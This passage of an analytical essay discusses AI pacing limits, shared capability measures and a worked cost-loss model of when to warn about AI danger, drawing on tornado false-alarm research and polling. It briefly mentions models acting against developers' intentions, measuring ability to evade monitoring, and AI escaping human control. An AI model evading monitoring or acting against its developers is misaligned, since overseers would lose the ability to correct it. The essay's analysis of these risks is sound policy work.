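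OpenAI suggested perplexity as a shared measure. A language model gives a probability to each word that might come next, and perplexity measures how well those predictions match the real text, with lower numbers meaning better predictions. In simplified form, if the model gives the correct words probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, its loss is the average of −ln *p*, and its perplexity is *e* to the power of the loss. A model that always gives the correct word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, about as uncertain as someone choosing among ten equally likely words. If the probability rises to one in five, perplexity falls to 5.

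Pachocki had proposed the measure eight days earlier and published OpenAI's results, even though this helped competitors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thanked the company and called perplexity a good candidate for one such measure. A commenter he quotes thought it much better than measuring computing power, because much of recent progress seems to come from using that power more efficiently. McCandlish's disclosure about Claude supports the point.

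Anthropic replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's figures and offered to work on shared measures, but saw three drawbacks in a limit based on loss. The first is that loss measures how well a model predicts text, which it learns in the first stage of training. In the second stage, developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results on tasks such as writing code. Two models with the same loss can have very different abilities after this second stage.

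Kaplan's figures, reported in 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), show that a model with lower loss is not always more capable. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of general capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

Kaplan also warned that a developer could change its training so that the loss looked worse while the model remained just as capable. If a limit applied only to the first stage of training, companies would put more effort into the second, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and it has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

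Kaplan would add measures of a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. These qualities are closer to the danger than loss is, but harder to measure in a way that rivals will accept. Anthropic, for instance, uses its own capability index. Several measures together are harder to cheat than a single number, but they leave more room for argument. Developers could start with loss as a rough common measure and add better ones as they agree on them, provided nobody treats an acceptable loss as proof that a model is safe.

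### Who decides that the line has been crossed

A developer usually knows most about its model, but it also loses money if it finds that the model has passed a danger threshold. Government institutes have less to lose and can often test models well, but the American and British ones cannot forbid a release. Governments have that power, though the June order against Anthropic's models showed how badly using it can go when officials act on evidence that outsiders cannot examine.

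*Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty (linkpost TIME)* describes a 2024 plan for countries to halt dangerous AI development once AI came too close to escaping human control. Under the plan, national AI safety institutes would decide when that point had come. One reader called it clickbait to announce a solution but leave the crucial details for the institutes to work out later. The complaint is fair, but the alternative is to set the details before anyone understands them, which is the mistake supporters of waiting fear most.

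Lifland doubts that any process can avoid contested judgments, because the science of risk assessment is still poor. He supports the blocking power anyway, because he trusts companies even less to weigh the risks and benefits of their own work. But he would rather control the pace of development by capping the computing power that developers use for AI research. Officials could enforce that limit without deciding how dangerous each model is.

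It also matters whether safeguards are the default when test results are unclear. Several developers added safeguards against biological weapons in 2025 because their tests could not rule the danger out. Under a rule like that, a developer that wants to avoid the safeguards has a reason to improve its tests. If the rule instead requires proof of danger, the same developer benefits when tests remain unclear.

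Someone also has to decide when a limit can change. A limit that people can raise still restrains a developer until they raise it, so Downes (2026) goes too far in *People must remain in control of the future* by treating OpenAI's evolving limits as no limits at all. A limit may also need revising because a test proves too easy or a new safeguard removes the danger. But a developer whose new model has just crossed a threshold has the strongest incentive to find fault with that threshold, and under a voluntary policy it can act on its own objections.

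A law could let developers argue for revising a threshold but give the decision to someone else. It could also apply revised thresholds only to future models, so that the old rule would still cover the model that triggered it. OpenAI's proposal has neither protection. Amodei's would let the government decide whether to block a model, though the same companies may pressure officials.

### What a modest request costs

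People who ask only for preparations hope to avoid losing credibility over a false alarm. If nobody ever needs the tools for slowing AI development, the July signatories can say that they asked for a precaution and never predicted that anyone would use it. But audiences may not remember that distinction. Fortune (2026) described the request accurately, while ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a wire story on the same letter, began by saying that the signatories had urged the government to slow the pace of development, which they had not done.

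The letter also warned that companies might be close to automating AI research. If that takes much longer, the signatories could look wrong even though their request was cautious. A modest request probably limits the damage to their credibility, because journalists and opponents have less to ridicule and anyone can check what the signatories asked for. Signatories still need to state the odds and the timescale clearly.

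A modest measure may also use up support that a stronger one would need. Legislators have limited time, and once they have passed an AI law they may feel they have dealt with the problem. The mathematician Olle Häggström fears that the steps on offer are far too small. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour, and he thinks the driver should stop. He had earlier described Amodei's plan as slowing to 50, but he revised this to 85 after reading about the 14-day wait.

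Other people who want stronger action welcome small steps. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, called the July letter the most important in years, partly because so many people inside the companies had signed it. Lifland, who favours pausing AI research as soon as possible, thinks even a 14-day wait gives developers useful practice. Both hope that people who have taken one step will find the next one easier. Anthropic supported California's disclosure law in 2025 and was calling for much stronger federal rules a year later, which fits that hope. But new evidence of danger arrived in between, so the California law may have had little to do with Anthropic's later position.

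A weak law can also directly block a stronger one. If Congress passed modest rules that overrode state laws on the same subject, California could not pass stricter ones. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees. He would let federal law override state rules on the most capable models only on the specific points it already covers. Amodei would also keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they complied with the new rules.

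## A worked model of when to warn

Anyone who fears a danger from AI has to decide how likely it must be before they warn others. Weather forecasters make the same decision before every storm, using a simple rule. The rule leaves out credibility and lead time, which are the main points of disagreement between people who warn early and people who wait.

### The cost-loss rule

Suppose responding to a warning costs *C* whether or not the danger comes, and prevents a loss *L* if it does come. If the danger has probability *p*, people who do nothing lose *pL* on average, while people who respond lose *C*. A warning is therefore worth giving when *pL* is greater than *C*, which means *p* is greater than *C*/*L*. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on an AI weather model, applies this rule to extreme weather and credits it to a 1952 article by Thompson.

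Roulston and Smith (2004) apply the rule to Aesop's fable in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*. They suppose six villagers each lose an hour's work, worth $10, when they run to help the boy, and a wolf would kill three sheep worth $200 each. *C* is then $60 and *L* is $600, so the boy should shout whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10 per cent. If he always shouted at exactly 10 per cent, nine in ten alarms would be false. Answering every alarm would still leave the villagers no worse off on average than staying at home, but in the fable they gave up after two or three false alarms.

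Katja Grace made a similar calculation in 2026 with AI in mind. If losing the flock is a hundred times worse than a needless trip up the hill, it is worth accepting up to 99 false alarms to stop one attack. She complained that people now treat even one unfulfilled warning as an embarrassment, so those who see real risks from AI are afraid to mention them.

One reader replied that the shepherd and the neighbours may have different ratios. If a wolf would do the shepherd a hundred times as much harm as an alarm, but do the neighbours only ten times as much, a twentieth false alarm could be worth giving but not worth answering. Then nobody would come for the twenty-first, even if there was a wolf. Ratios can differ over AI too. A researcher who counts the interests of future generations will put *L* far higher than a minister who has to win an election, and a company that would have to pay for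 new rules will put *C* higher than either. Someone who uses only their own ratio to decide when to warn may lose their audience.

Warners also face personal risks that the public's cost-loss ratio doesn't include. *Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) found across ten studies with 5,342 participants that people hesitate to warn about unlikely but very large risks because they expect blame if nothing happens. In one study, participants imagined they were experts who saw a 5 per cent chance of a deadly new virus within three years. A $10 billion vaccine would prevent all the harm. Under the cost-loss rule, the vaccine is worth buying if the virus would do more than $200 billion of damage, and this virus would kill millions. Participants were still modestly less willing to warn under their own names than anonymously (4.56 against 5.25 on a seven-point scale).

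People are also bad at adjusting to the size of a loss. In *Wait and See or Take Preventive Action?*, Tan and Basten gave 180 students an imaginary machine that became more likely to break down over time, and let them pay for maintenance whenever they chose. When a breakdown cost four times as much as maintenance, the best policy was to pay once the chance of failure passed 25 per cent. When it cost ten times as much, the best threshold was 10 per cent. The students adjusted much less than that, acting too early when the loss was small and too late when it was large. They were playing for a few yuan, so the experiment is weak evidence of how officials treat a catastrophe, but it is a reason to write the numbers down instead of relying on intuition.

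### When people stop listening

The cost-loss rule assumes that people respond to every warning. Roulston and Smith instead let the response rate fall as false alarms increase. In their simplest version, forecasts are spread evenly between 0 and 100 per cent, and the share of people who respond equals the threshold *t* at which the forecaster warns. If the forecaster warns at 20 per cent, one person in five responds; at 80 per cent, four in five do.

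The harm on days with a warning is proportional to 1 − *t*². Multiplying this by the share who respond gives *t*(1 − *t*²). If responding costs almost nothing, the best threshold maximises this product, so 1 − 3*t*² = 0 and *t* is about 58 per cent. Under the plain cost-loss rule, the same forecaster should warn at almost any probability. Roulston and Smith point out that Britain's Met Office used a threshold of 60 per cent for early warnings of severe weather, and that public impatience with false alarms might justify it.

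The benefit of holding back depends on the audience. When a loss was a hundred times the cost of responding, and people were only mildly impatient, Roulston and Smith found that raising the warning threshold from 1 per cent to about 30 per cent could cut average costs by more than half. But when people were very impatient and confident forecasts were rare, a higher threshold saved less than 5 per cent, because such people respond only to near-certain forecasts, which the forecaster can rarely give. AI probably resembles this second case, at least for dangers with no precedent, so waiting to be sure would do little good.

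Roulston and Smith fix the audience's impatience in advance, whereas Sawada, Kanai and Kotani (2021), in *Socio-meteorology*, let trust change. They simulated a thousand years of floods in which trust rose after each correct warning and fell after each false alarm or missed flood. Even when responding cost nothing, forecasters did best by holding back their weaker warnings, because every false alarm left people less prepared for the next flood. This mattered more where floods were rare, since people forgot the last one and forecasters had few chances to win back trust. An AI catastrophe would be rarer still. But Sawada and colleagues acknowledge that their treatment of trust is simple and that researchers still dispute whether false alarms have this effect on real people.

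An agency that guards its reputation may also stop being honest. *Warning Against Recurring Risks*, a mathematical study prompted by the World Health Organization's pandemic alerts, models an agency that wants people to respond today and to believe it next time. The agency's best strategy is to play down the danger when its reputation is poor and sometimes to exaggerate it when its reputation is very good. It tells everything it knows only when its reputation is middling. People who think experts have a duty of candour would reject both playing down and exaggerating the danger, even if they worked.

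### Waiting for a better forecast

A forecaster can also put off the decision. Suppose a precaution costs 10 today or 20 tomorrow, the loss is 100, and the chance of the loss is 20 per cent. The cost-loss rule favours acting today, because 20 per cent is above 10/100. But if tomorrow's forecast will be perfect, waiting costs only 4 on average, because there is a one-in-five chance of having to pay 20. Waiting costs 20 on average if tomorrow's forecast will be no better than today's, or if it will be perfect but come too late for anyone to act. Waiting is better only if the evidence improves in time to act on it.

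*Decide Now or Wait for the Next Forecast?* (2020) works out the general case. Whether to act now or wait depends on how likely the next forecast is to be alarming enough to act on, and on how likely the harm is even if that forecast isn't.

Blum and Paté-Cornell (2018), in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, apply similar reasoning to an intelligence analyst who can alert a leader now or wait for more signals. Each response plan needs a minimum lead time, and an alert that leaves less time than that counts as a failure. They test the model on the 1941 attack on Pearl Harbor, before which the Japanese fleet stopped using its radios. Analysts misread the silence, which was strong evidence that something was happening. Someone waiting for clear evidence can make the same mistake by treating a lack of signals as reassurance.

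Blum and Paté-Cornell assume that the analyst and the leader want the same things, and they leave out the analyst's reputation. Both simplifications matter for a public warning about AI.

### Adding credibility and lead time

The following model is an illustration made for this text. It compares warning early with waiting for clear evidence, and it measures every outcome as a share of the harm the danger would do. It uses seven quantities:

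- *q* is the chance that the danger comes soon, within the period the audience has in mind.
- *h* is the chance that people heed an early warning.
- *u* is the share of the harm that they avert if they heed it.
- *d* is the share of later influence that the warner loses if the early warning seems wrong.
- *e* is the chance that clear evidence comes before the harm.
- *k* is the chance that people heed that evidence.
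- *s* is the share of the harm that they can still avert by then.

Waiting averts harm only if the evidence comes, people heed it and some time remains. On average, it therefore averts a share *W* = *e* × *k* × *s* of the harm.

Suppose first that the danger comes soon. A person who waited averts *W*. A person who warned early has a chance *h* of averting *u*. If people ignore the early warning, the warner can still use clear evidence later to avert *W*, so the expected total is *hu* + (1 − *h*)*W*. This is *h*(*u* − *W*) more than waiting averts. Since the danger comes soon only with probability *q*, the expected gain from warning early is *q* × *h* × (*u* − *W*).

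Now suppose the danger does not come soon, and a similar one comes later. A person who kept quiet can avert *W* of it, but a person who warned early has lost a share *d* of their influence and averts only (1 − *d*)*W*. The expected loss from warning early is therefore (1 − *q*) × *d* × *W*.

Warning early is better when the gain is larger than the loss:

*q* × *h* × (*u* − *W*) > (1 − *q*) × *d* × *W*

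Dividing both sides by (1 − *q*) × *W* gives the break-even value of *d*, which is the largest loss of influence at which an early warning is still worthwhile:

break-even *d* = *q*/(1 − *q*) × *h* × (*u* − *W*)/*W*

### Trying some numbers

This example uses invented inputs. A danger has a one-in-five chance of coming soon (*q* = 0.2). An early warning has a one-in-five chance of success (*h* = 0.2), and if people heed it, they avert all the harm (*u* = 1). Clear evidence is fairly likely to come in time (*e* = 0.7) and to persuade people (*k* = 0.8), but by then they can avert only half the harm (*s* = 0.5).

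*W* is 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.28. The gain from warning early is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.72 = 0.0288, and the loss is 0.8 × 0.28 × *d* = 0.224*d*. The two are equal when *d* is about 13 per cent, so the warner should speak early if an apparent mistake would reduce their later influence by less than that, and otherwise wait.

| Inputs | *W* | Break-even *d* |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.28 | about 13% |
| Little time left after clear evidence (*s* = 0.2) | 0.11 | about 40% |
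| Plenty of time left after clear evidence (*s* = 0.9) | 0.50 | about 5% |
| Early warning averts only half the harm (*u* = 0.5, *s* = 0.5) | 0.28 | about 4% |

If clear evidence comes so late that people can avert only a fifth of the harm, an early warning can add more. The warner also loses less by risking their influence, because it would be worth little by the time the evidence arrived. Both effects favour warning early, and the break-even value triples. If people can still avert nine-tenths of the harm after the evidence arrives, both effects favour waiting.

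In the last row, waiting is as good as it was at first, but an early warning lets people avert only half the harm, perhaps because nobody yet knows what to do. The advantage of speaking shrinks from 0.72 to 0.22, while the influence at stake stays the same. If *u* fell below 0.28, an early warning would not be worth giving even if it did no damage to the speaker's credibility.

The break-even value also depends heavily on *q*, the chance that the danger comes soon. With the first set of inputs, lowering *q* from one in five to one in ten cuts the break-even value to about 6 per cent, and raising it to one in two lifts the value to about 51 per cent. Conversely, if an apparent false alarm would reduce later influence by 30 per cent, a warning is worthwhile only if the danger has at least a 37 per cent chance of coming soon. Grace's shepherd, who risks no credibility, could shout even if the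 chance were 1 per cent.

### What the model leaves out

The model leaves out any loss from heeding a false alarm. If that loss is a share *c* of the harm, the warner should add (1 − *q*) × *h* × *c* to the loss from warning early. When *c* is 1 per cent, which is Grace's ratio of one to a hundred, the break-even value falls only from 13 to 12 per cent. It falls to 9 per cent when *c* is 5 per cent, and no early warning is worthwhile when *c* reaches 18 per cent. So the omission hardly matters for a warning that leads to more testing, but it could determine whether to warn early if the warning would lead to a long halt.

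An early response may also leave behind something useful, such as trained inspectors or a reporting law, if the danger comes late. This benefit enters the calculation in the same way as *c*, but with the opposite effect. If the response averts an extra 5 per cent of the later harm, the break-even value rises from 13 to about 16 per cent.

The model also assumes that a similar danger will certainly come later, which favours waiting. If the chance is only 50 per cent, lost influence matters half as much and the break-even value doubles to about 26 per cent. Staying silent can also reduce influence, as it does in Sawada and colleagues' simulation when forecasters miss a flood. A correct warning may look like a false alarm because people heeded it, but with the first set of inputs that happens at most one time in 25, so including it makes little difference.

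Researchers who might warn about AI danger often share a reputation, so one who stays silent to protect their influence can still lose it through a colleague's false alarm, which is a reason to speak. But their colleagues can all reason the same way, and together they may use up credibility that each would have protected if it were theirs alone.

For a private warning, *d* is smaller because fewer people learn of the mistake. The effect on *h* is less clear. A security official may take a confidential briefing more seriously than a headline, or may lock it in a safe, as Lyman Briggs did. If officials are half as likely as the public to act, the break-even value halves to about 6 per cent, so a private warning is worth giving only if a mistake would do little damage to credibility.

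### Where the two sides disagree

People who agree on *q* can still choose differently, but many disagree about *q* itself. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's 2023 forecast implies a small *q* for any warning the public takes to be about the next few years, while Dario Amodei's 2026 forecasts imply a much larger one. A warner can also raise *q*, without any change in the danger, by making clear to the audience that the warning covers a longer period. But officials may then feel less need to act now, which lowers *h*.

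Jack Clark's example of an overworked official is an argument that *h* is low, and MIRI thinks mild language makes *h* lower still. Ó hÉigeartaigh's scenario for 2028 and Amodei's complaint about polarisation suggest that *d* is large. MIRI expects *d* to be small for people who speak plainly, and Scott Alexander thinks it should be small for warnings that gave modest odds. The evidence on how much a premature warning damages credibility is mixed.

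When Amodei said that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, he was claiming that *u* was low for a pause. But *u* could still have been higher for other requests, such as training officials. Eli Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, which is a reason to think *s* is low.

Slow institutions strengthen the case for warning early only if they reduce what people can achieve after a late warning by a larger proportion than after an early one. If the proportion is the same, *u* and *W* shrink together and the break-even value does not change. With *u* at 0.5 and *s* at 0.25, for example, it is still 13 per cent. Slowness is likely to do more damage to the late response when a law takes three years to pass and waiting for clear evidence leaves only one year to act.

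In his essay on fire alarms, Eliezer Yudkowsky mainly argues that *k* is low, and MIRI's doubts about demonstrations imply that *e* and *s* are also low. Toby Ord is more hopeful about *e* and *k*, and Amodei's change of position in 2026 is one example of evidence persuading someone who had been waiting for it. Halving *e* or *k* has the same effect as halving *s*, and with the first set of inputs it raises the break-even value from 13 to about 31 per cent.

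But *k* and *h* are unlikely to be independent. Officials who ignore clear evidence because they are busy or under pressure from companies will probably ignore an early warning too. If both chances fall by half, to *k* = 0.4 and *h* = 0.1, the break-even value is about 15 per cent, only slightly higher than at the start. Anyone who argues for warning early because people will ignore clear evidence also has to explain why those people would listen to an early warning.

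## Whether premature warnings cost credibility

The model doesn't specify the size of *d*, the share of later influence that a warner loses if an early warning seems wrong. Nobody has measured it for AI, partly because losing credibility can mean several things. Listeners may stop trusting the person who gave the warning, stop believing in the danger no matter who describes it, or still believe in it but become less willing to act. These effects don't always occur together. For example, a homeowner may distrust the local weather forecaster but still take shelter when the siren sounds, or trust the forecaster and stay upstairs.

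The best measurements come from tornado warnings in the United States. About three quarters of these warnings are false alarms, meaning that no tornado touches down in the warned area while the warning is in force. The share varies by place, so researchers can check whether people who live with more false alarms take warnings less seriously.

### Three studies of tornado warnings

In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), the economists Simmons and Sutter studied deaths and injuries from American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004. Using a regression to hold other measured factors constant, they estimated that a tornado would kill 12 to 29 per cent more people and injure 14 to 32 per cent more where the share of warnings that were false alarms was one standard deviation higher (a fairly ordinary difference between areas). The effect appeared whichever areas and periods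 they used to calculate the share.

Simmons and Sutter did not observe how people responded to the sirens. People may have died because they ignored a warning or because they had nowhere safe to go, and a regression can adjust only for measured conditions.

Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, asked people what they had done during 17 tornadoes or tornado warnings between 2008 and 2010. Interviewers telephoned households in the affected areas within a month and completed 804 interviews. The researchers compared people's actions with their county's actual share of false alarms over three years and with their own impressions of how common false alarms were.

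Those impressions were mostly far too low. About 65 per cent of people rated the frequency of false alarms at 1 or 2 on a scale from 1 ("never") to 10 ("all the time"), although in most of the areas more than half of all warnings were false. The actual share of warnings that were false predicted whether people acted, but their ratings did not. The published coefficients imply that when this share was ten percentage points higher, the odds of taking any protective action were about 18 per cent lower, and the odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing were about 39 per cent lower.

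Trainor and colleagues advise caution about this result. The response rate was 11 per cent, and the sample overrepresented women, white people and people over 65. The 804 respondents lived in only 17 places, so the finding depends on comparing a small number of false-alarm rates. Some places had violent tornadoes and others had none, but the regression did not control for storm strength. If the places with the most false alarms had the weakest storms, people there may have had less reason to take shelter.

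*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found no such effect in four surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States. Neither a county's actual share of false alarms nor its number of warnings predicted whether people took protective action. People thought warnings were more accurate than they were. Oddly, people were more likely to take shelter if they thought false alarms were more common, and also if they thought warnings were more accurate. Perhaps people who follow the weather closely have stronger opinions about warnings and also respond to them more. The surveys relied on people's own accounts of their behaviour and covered a single region, where counties may differ too little for an effect to show.

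These results can all be true. Suppose that 70 households in 100 normally shelter, and that years of false alarms reduce this to 65. The number that shelter falls by only 7 per cent, which a survey could easily miss, but the number left exposed rises from 30 to 35, or 17 per cent. If deaths rise in proportion, that is within the range Simmons and Sutter found. Alternatively, places with many false alarms may have some further disadvantage, such as flimsier houses, that the regression did not capture.

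It is harder to explain why the actual share of false alarms would affect people who don't know what it is. They may have learned from experience without being able to put a number on it, or the share may be a proxy for some other feature of the place, and Trainor and colleagues could not tell which.

Their interviews also showed that people mean different things by a false alarm. About 41 per cent described a reasonable warning of something that then didn't happen, such as a funnel cloud that never touched the ground. Another 35 per cent described a warning that nobody should have given, and some of these people thought forecasters had lied. People who trusted their local forecasters thought false alarms were rarer, wherever they lived. But in the main analysis, neither trust nor a person's definition of a false alarm predicted whether the people interviewed took protective action.

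### Fewer false alarms and less notice

After tornadoes killed hundreds of Americans in 2011, the US National Weather Service began to wait for more evidence before issuing warnings. It had surveyed residents of Joplin, Missouri, where one of that year's worst tornadoes struck, and concluded that frequent sirens had made many of them complacent. Harold Brooks, a scientist at the National Severe Storms Laboratory, told The Christian Science Monitor that forecasters had adopted "a higher threshold for warning" and had not become more skilful (*Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*). The last two rows of the table are calculated from the first two, assuming that forecasters issued one warning for each tornado they caught.

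| | 2011 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of warnings that were false alarms | 73% | 70% |
| Share of tornadoes that had a warning | 75% | 58% |
| Average notice | 15 minutes | 8 minutes |
| False alarms for every 100 tornadoes | about 203 | about 135 |
| Missed tornadoes for every 100 | 25 | 42 |

The share of warnings that were false alarms barely changed, but the number of false alarms fell by a third because forecasters issued far fewer warnings. They also missed 17 more tornadoes in every 100, or one more missed tornado for every four false alarms avoided, and average warning time fell by almost half. Under the cost-loss rule, the change seems to have done more harm than good, since being caught by a tornado is far worse than taking shelter needlessly four times.

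Issuing fewer tornado warnings might still be worthwhile. Many of the missed tornadoes were probably weak ones that crossed fields and forests, as an emergency manager in Minnesota pointed out, and people might respond better to the warnings that remained. James Spann, a television forecaster in Alabama, had no doubt that false alarms had killed people in 2011, and said he would gladly accept slightly shorter notice to reduce them. In his area, false alarms had fallen sharply while notice had shortened only slightly.

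By the spring of 2017, nobody had shown that the change saved lives, because no season as severe as 2011 had tested it. Simmons and Sutter had also given a reason to doubt it, in a study that supporters of the change often cited. They found that false alarms and short notice affected casualties by about the same amount, which suggested that the Weather Service could not save lives by trading one for the other. Simmons still saw merit in reducing false alarms.

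### Why AI is different

Tornado warnings are frequent, cover less than an hour and come from one official source, and residents soon find out whether a warning was right. Public warnings about AI have none of these features, so the comparison is weak. Some of the differences favour warning early, and others favour waiting.

Someone who has heard fifty tornado warnings will hardly change their opinion of the warnings because of one more. Prominent warnings about AI are much rarer, so one conspicuous failure could do more damage. But people may never all agree that an AI warning has failed. Neither the pause letter nor the extinction statement gave a date for disaster, so neither has strictly been proved wrong, although many people feel that both have.

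Warnings about AI come from many sources, so someone who has stopped listening to one AI company can still listen to a university researcher or a rival company, whereas a resident who distrusts the Weather Service has few alternatives. But people who worry about AI share a reputation, so one source's premature warning can also reduce trust in the others.

The most important difference between tornado warnings and AI warnings is that nobody doubts that tornadoes exist. A false alarm can make people slower to shelter, but it can't persuade them that tornadoes are imaginary. Many people do doubt that AI could escape human control, and they may treat a quiet year as evidence that it can't. The tornado studies don't measure this kind of lost credibility. Sheltering from a tornado also takes only a few minutes, while a warning about AI may lead to a law that costs companies money for years.

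### What governments did after 2023

Dario Amodei's claim that the warnings of 2023 provoked a backlash is at least partly testable. If listeners had simply rejected the warnings, governments would probably have ignored them or soon backed away from them.

Governments paid more attention to AI risk after the extinction statement. About a week later, in June 2023, Britain announced that it would host the first international summit on AI safety. In September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the statement in her annual address to the European Parliament. In October President Joe Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the largest models to share safety test results with the government. In November, 28 countries, including the United States and China, joined the European Union in declaring at Bletchley Park that AI had the potential for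 "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Britain and the United States set up institutes to test models, and in December European negotiators agreed on the AI Act, which included duties for developers of general-purpose models.

No government ordered the six-month pause, so the pause letter failed in its main demand, though it helped draw attention to the subject. Nobody can say how much of the government activity that followed would have happened without the letter. ChatGPT had reached the public only in November 2022, and officials had their own reasons to be interested in AI. The European Union had been working on its AI law since 2021.

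The retreat came later. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the California safety-testing bill, in September 2024. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025. At a summit in Paris the following month, Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than safety, and the United States and Britain declined to sign the closing declaration. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute within days.

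This fits Amodei's account of how the mood changed, but the cause is less clear. Biden's AI order was one of 78 presidential actions that Trump revoked in a single document, so he would probably have revoked it after winning the election whatever anyone had written about extinction. Republicans had accused the order of hindering innovation and imposing left-wing ideas in their 2024 platform, which supports Amodei's complaint that the subject had become partisan but doesn't show that alarming language made it so. Competition with China and lobbying by companies were also pushing in the same direction.

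The retreat was also incomplete. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Many senators objected for reasons unrelated to catastrophe, such as protecting children or musicians, but they would not have voted that way if supporting AI rules had become politically damaging. California enacted SB 53 two months later. By the spring of 2026, Vance was questioning company heads about the dangers of Mythos, so the earlier warnings, whatever he thought of them, had not stopped him from responding to a new one.

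### Public concern since 2023

Polls are a better test of whether the public stopped believing in the danger. Their questions vary, and few ask about extinction, but none of the American results suggest that people dismissed the warnings as a false alarm and became less worried.

Public concern about AI rose during the year of the two statements. The Pew Research Center found that 38 per cent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in December 2022, and 52 per cent in August 2023. In Britain, YouGov (2023) had asked people for six years what they saw as the top threats to human survival, and the share who named AI suddenly rose by ten percentage points. ChatGPT's arrival could explain some or all of these increases, because people were encountering a capable chatbot for the first time while they read the warnings.

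The wording of questions does not seem to explain the early worry. After critics complained that a poll taken around the time of the pause letter had led people towards alarming answers, YouGov ran another with 1,000 American adult citizens. It asked first about the end of humanity from any cause, left out a question about AI becoming more intelligent than people, and moved the question about a pause to after the one about extinction, but the result was much the same.

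Three years later, Pew's figure was again 52 per cent, and only 9 per cent were more excited than concerned (Roser, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, 2026). Roser compared five surveys with different wording and found more negative than positive views in every one. So far, the quiet years that worried Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh have not reassured the public. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) found that Americans were using AI more while their opinion of it got worse.

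However, much of this concern is about other things, such as jobs. Gallup (2026) found that 79 per cent of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs over ten years, up from 73 per cent in 2025. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) also links young adults' rising concern to jobs. When YouGov (2026) let people choose several words for their feelings about advances in AI, 54 per cent chose "cautious", 47 per cent "concerned" and 38 per cent "skeptical". A person who chose "skeptical" may well think the technology is overrated.

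Polling on human survival is patchier. In November 2023 YouGov (2023) asked 1,989 American adults how concerned they were that AI would end the human race, and none of the five answers drew more than 25 per cent. A later YouGov poll found more concern about this than in March 2025. By September 2026, 73 per cent of respondents to a Quinnipiac poll that Roser includes were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. A threat to survival is milder than the end of the human race, so the wording may explain part of the difference from earlier polls.

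These figures are evidence against the claim that the early warnings destroyed belief in the danger. They don't prove that the warnings did no harm, because concern might have risen further without them, and by 2026 people had new incidents to worry about. They also provide little evidence about how much people trust those who gave the warnings.

The polls best support the part of Amodei's complaint about partisanship. In a YouGov survey taken from 18 to 21 September 2026, 53 per cent of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45 per cent of independents and 29 per cent of Republicans (*Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026). The gap between the parties is wide, but the share of Republicans who are concerned is still substantial.

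American opinion is also unusual. Gallup found more positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of the 37 countries it polled (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). The warnings of 2023 reached many of those countries too. Local experience of technology and work probably affects these broad feelings more than any open letter does.

### Acting on a warning from someone you distrust

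In April 2026, the month Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, compared the company to the boy who cried wolf, but he still told companies to act.

Sacks no longer trusts Anthropic, if he ever did, but he is still willing to respond to its warning. Anthropic had found specific software flaws, which a company can repair without forming any view of the people who found them. The villagers in the fable, by contrast, could not see the wolf from the village and had only the boy's word for it. Most people who hear a warning that AI may one day escape control must likewise rely on the word of whoever gives it.

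Sacks's remark is weaker evidence that past warnings caused the distrust. In October 2025 he had already accused Anthropic of using fear to get regulations that suited it, so he objected to its motives as well as its record. Someone who dislikes a company's politics has reason to bring up its unfulfilled warnings even if they didn't cause the distrust.

Karpf thinks Amodei is sincere but rejects his plan, because he doesn't think the industry should design its own supervision. He argues that evaluators with desks inside Anthropic would either end up working for the company or be outmatched by it. Karpf would object even if all of Amodei's predictions had been right. He also observes that readers who think Amodei is one of the good people in AI will find his essay responsible, while those who think he is a huckster will find "more hucksterdom". Similarly, in the tornado interviews, people's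 trust in the forecaster influenced how often they thought the forecaster was wrong.

A warner who has lost an audience's trust can ask someone else to deliver the message, or give the evidence to a testing institute the audience trusts. In the model, *d* may then be small, because the influence has moved to another speaker and the public has lost little. But if the audience has stopped believing in the danger itself, a new speaker won't help much, and every other warner loses influence too. If people still believe in the danger but are tired of being asked for sacrifices, asking for less may work when a better argument would not. Politicians who lost interest in AI safety in 2025 while voters stayed worried seem closest to this last case, although they were also hearing from companies that wanted them to lose interest.

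### Jacob Coxon's resignation

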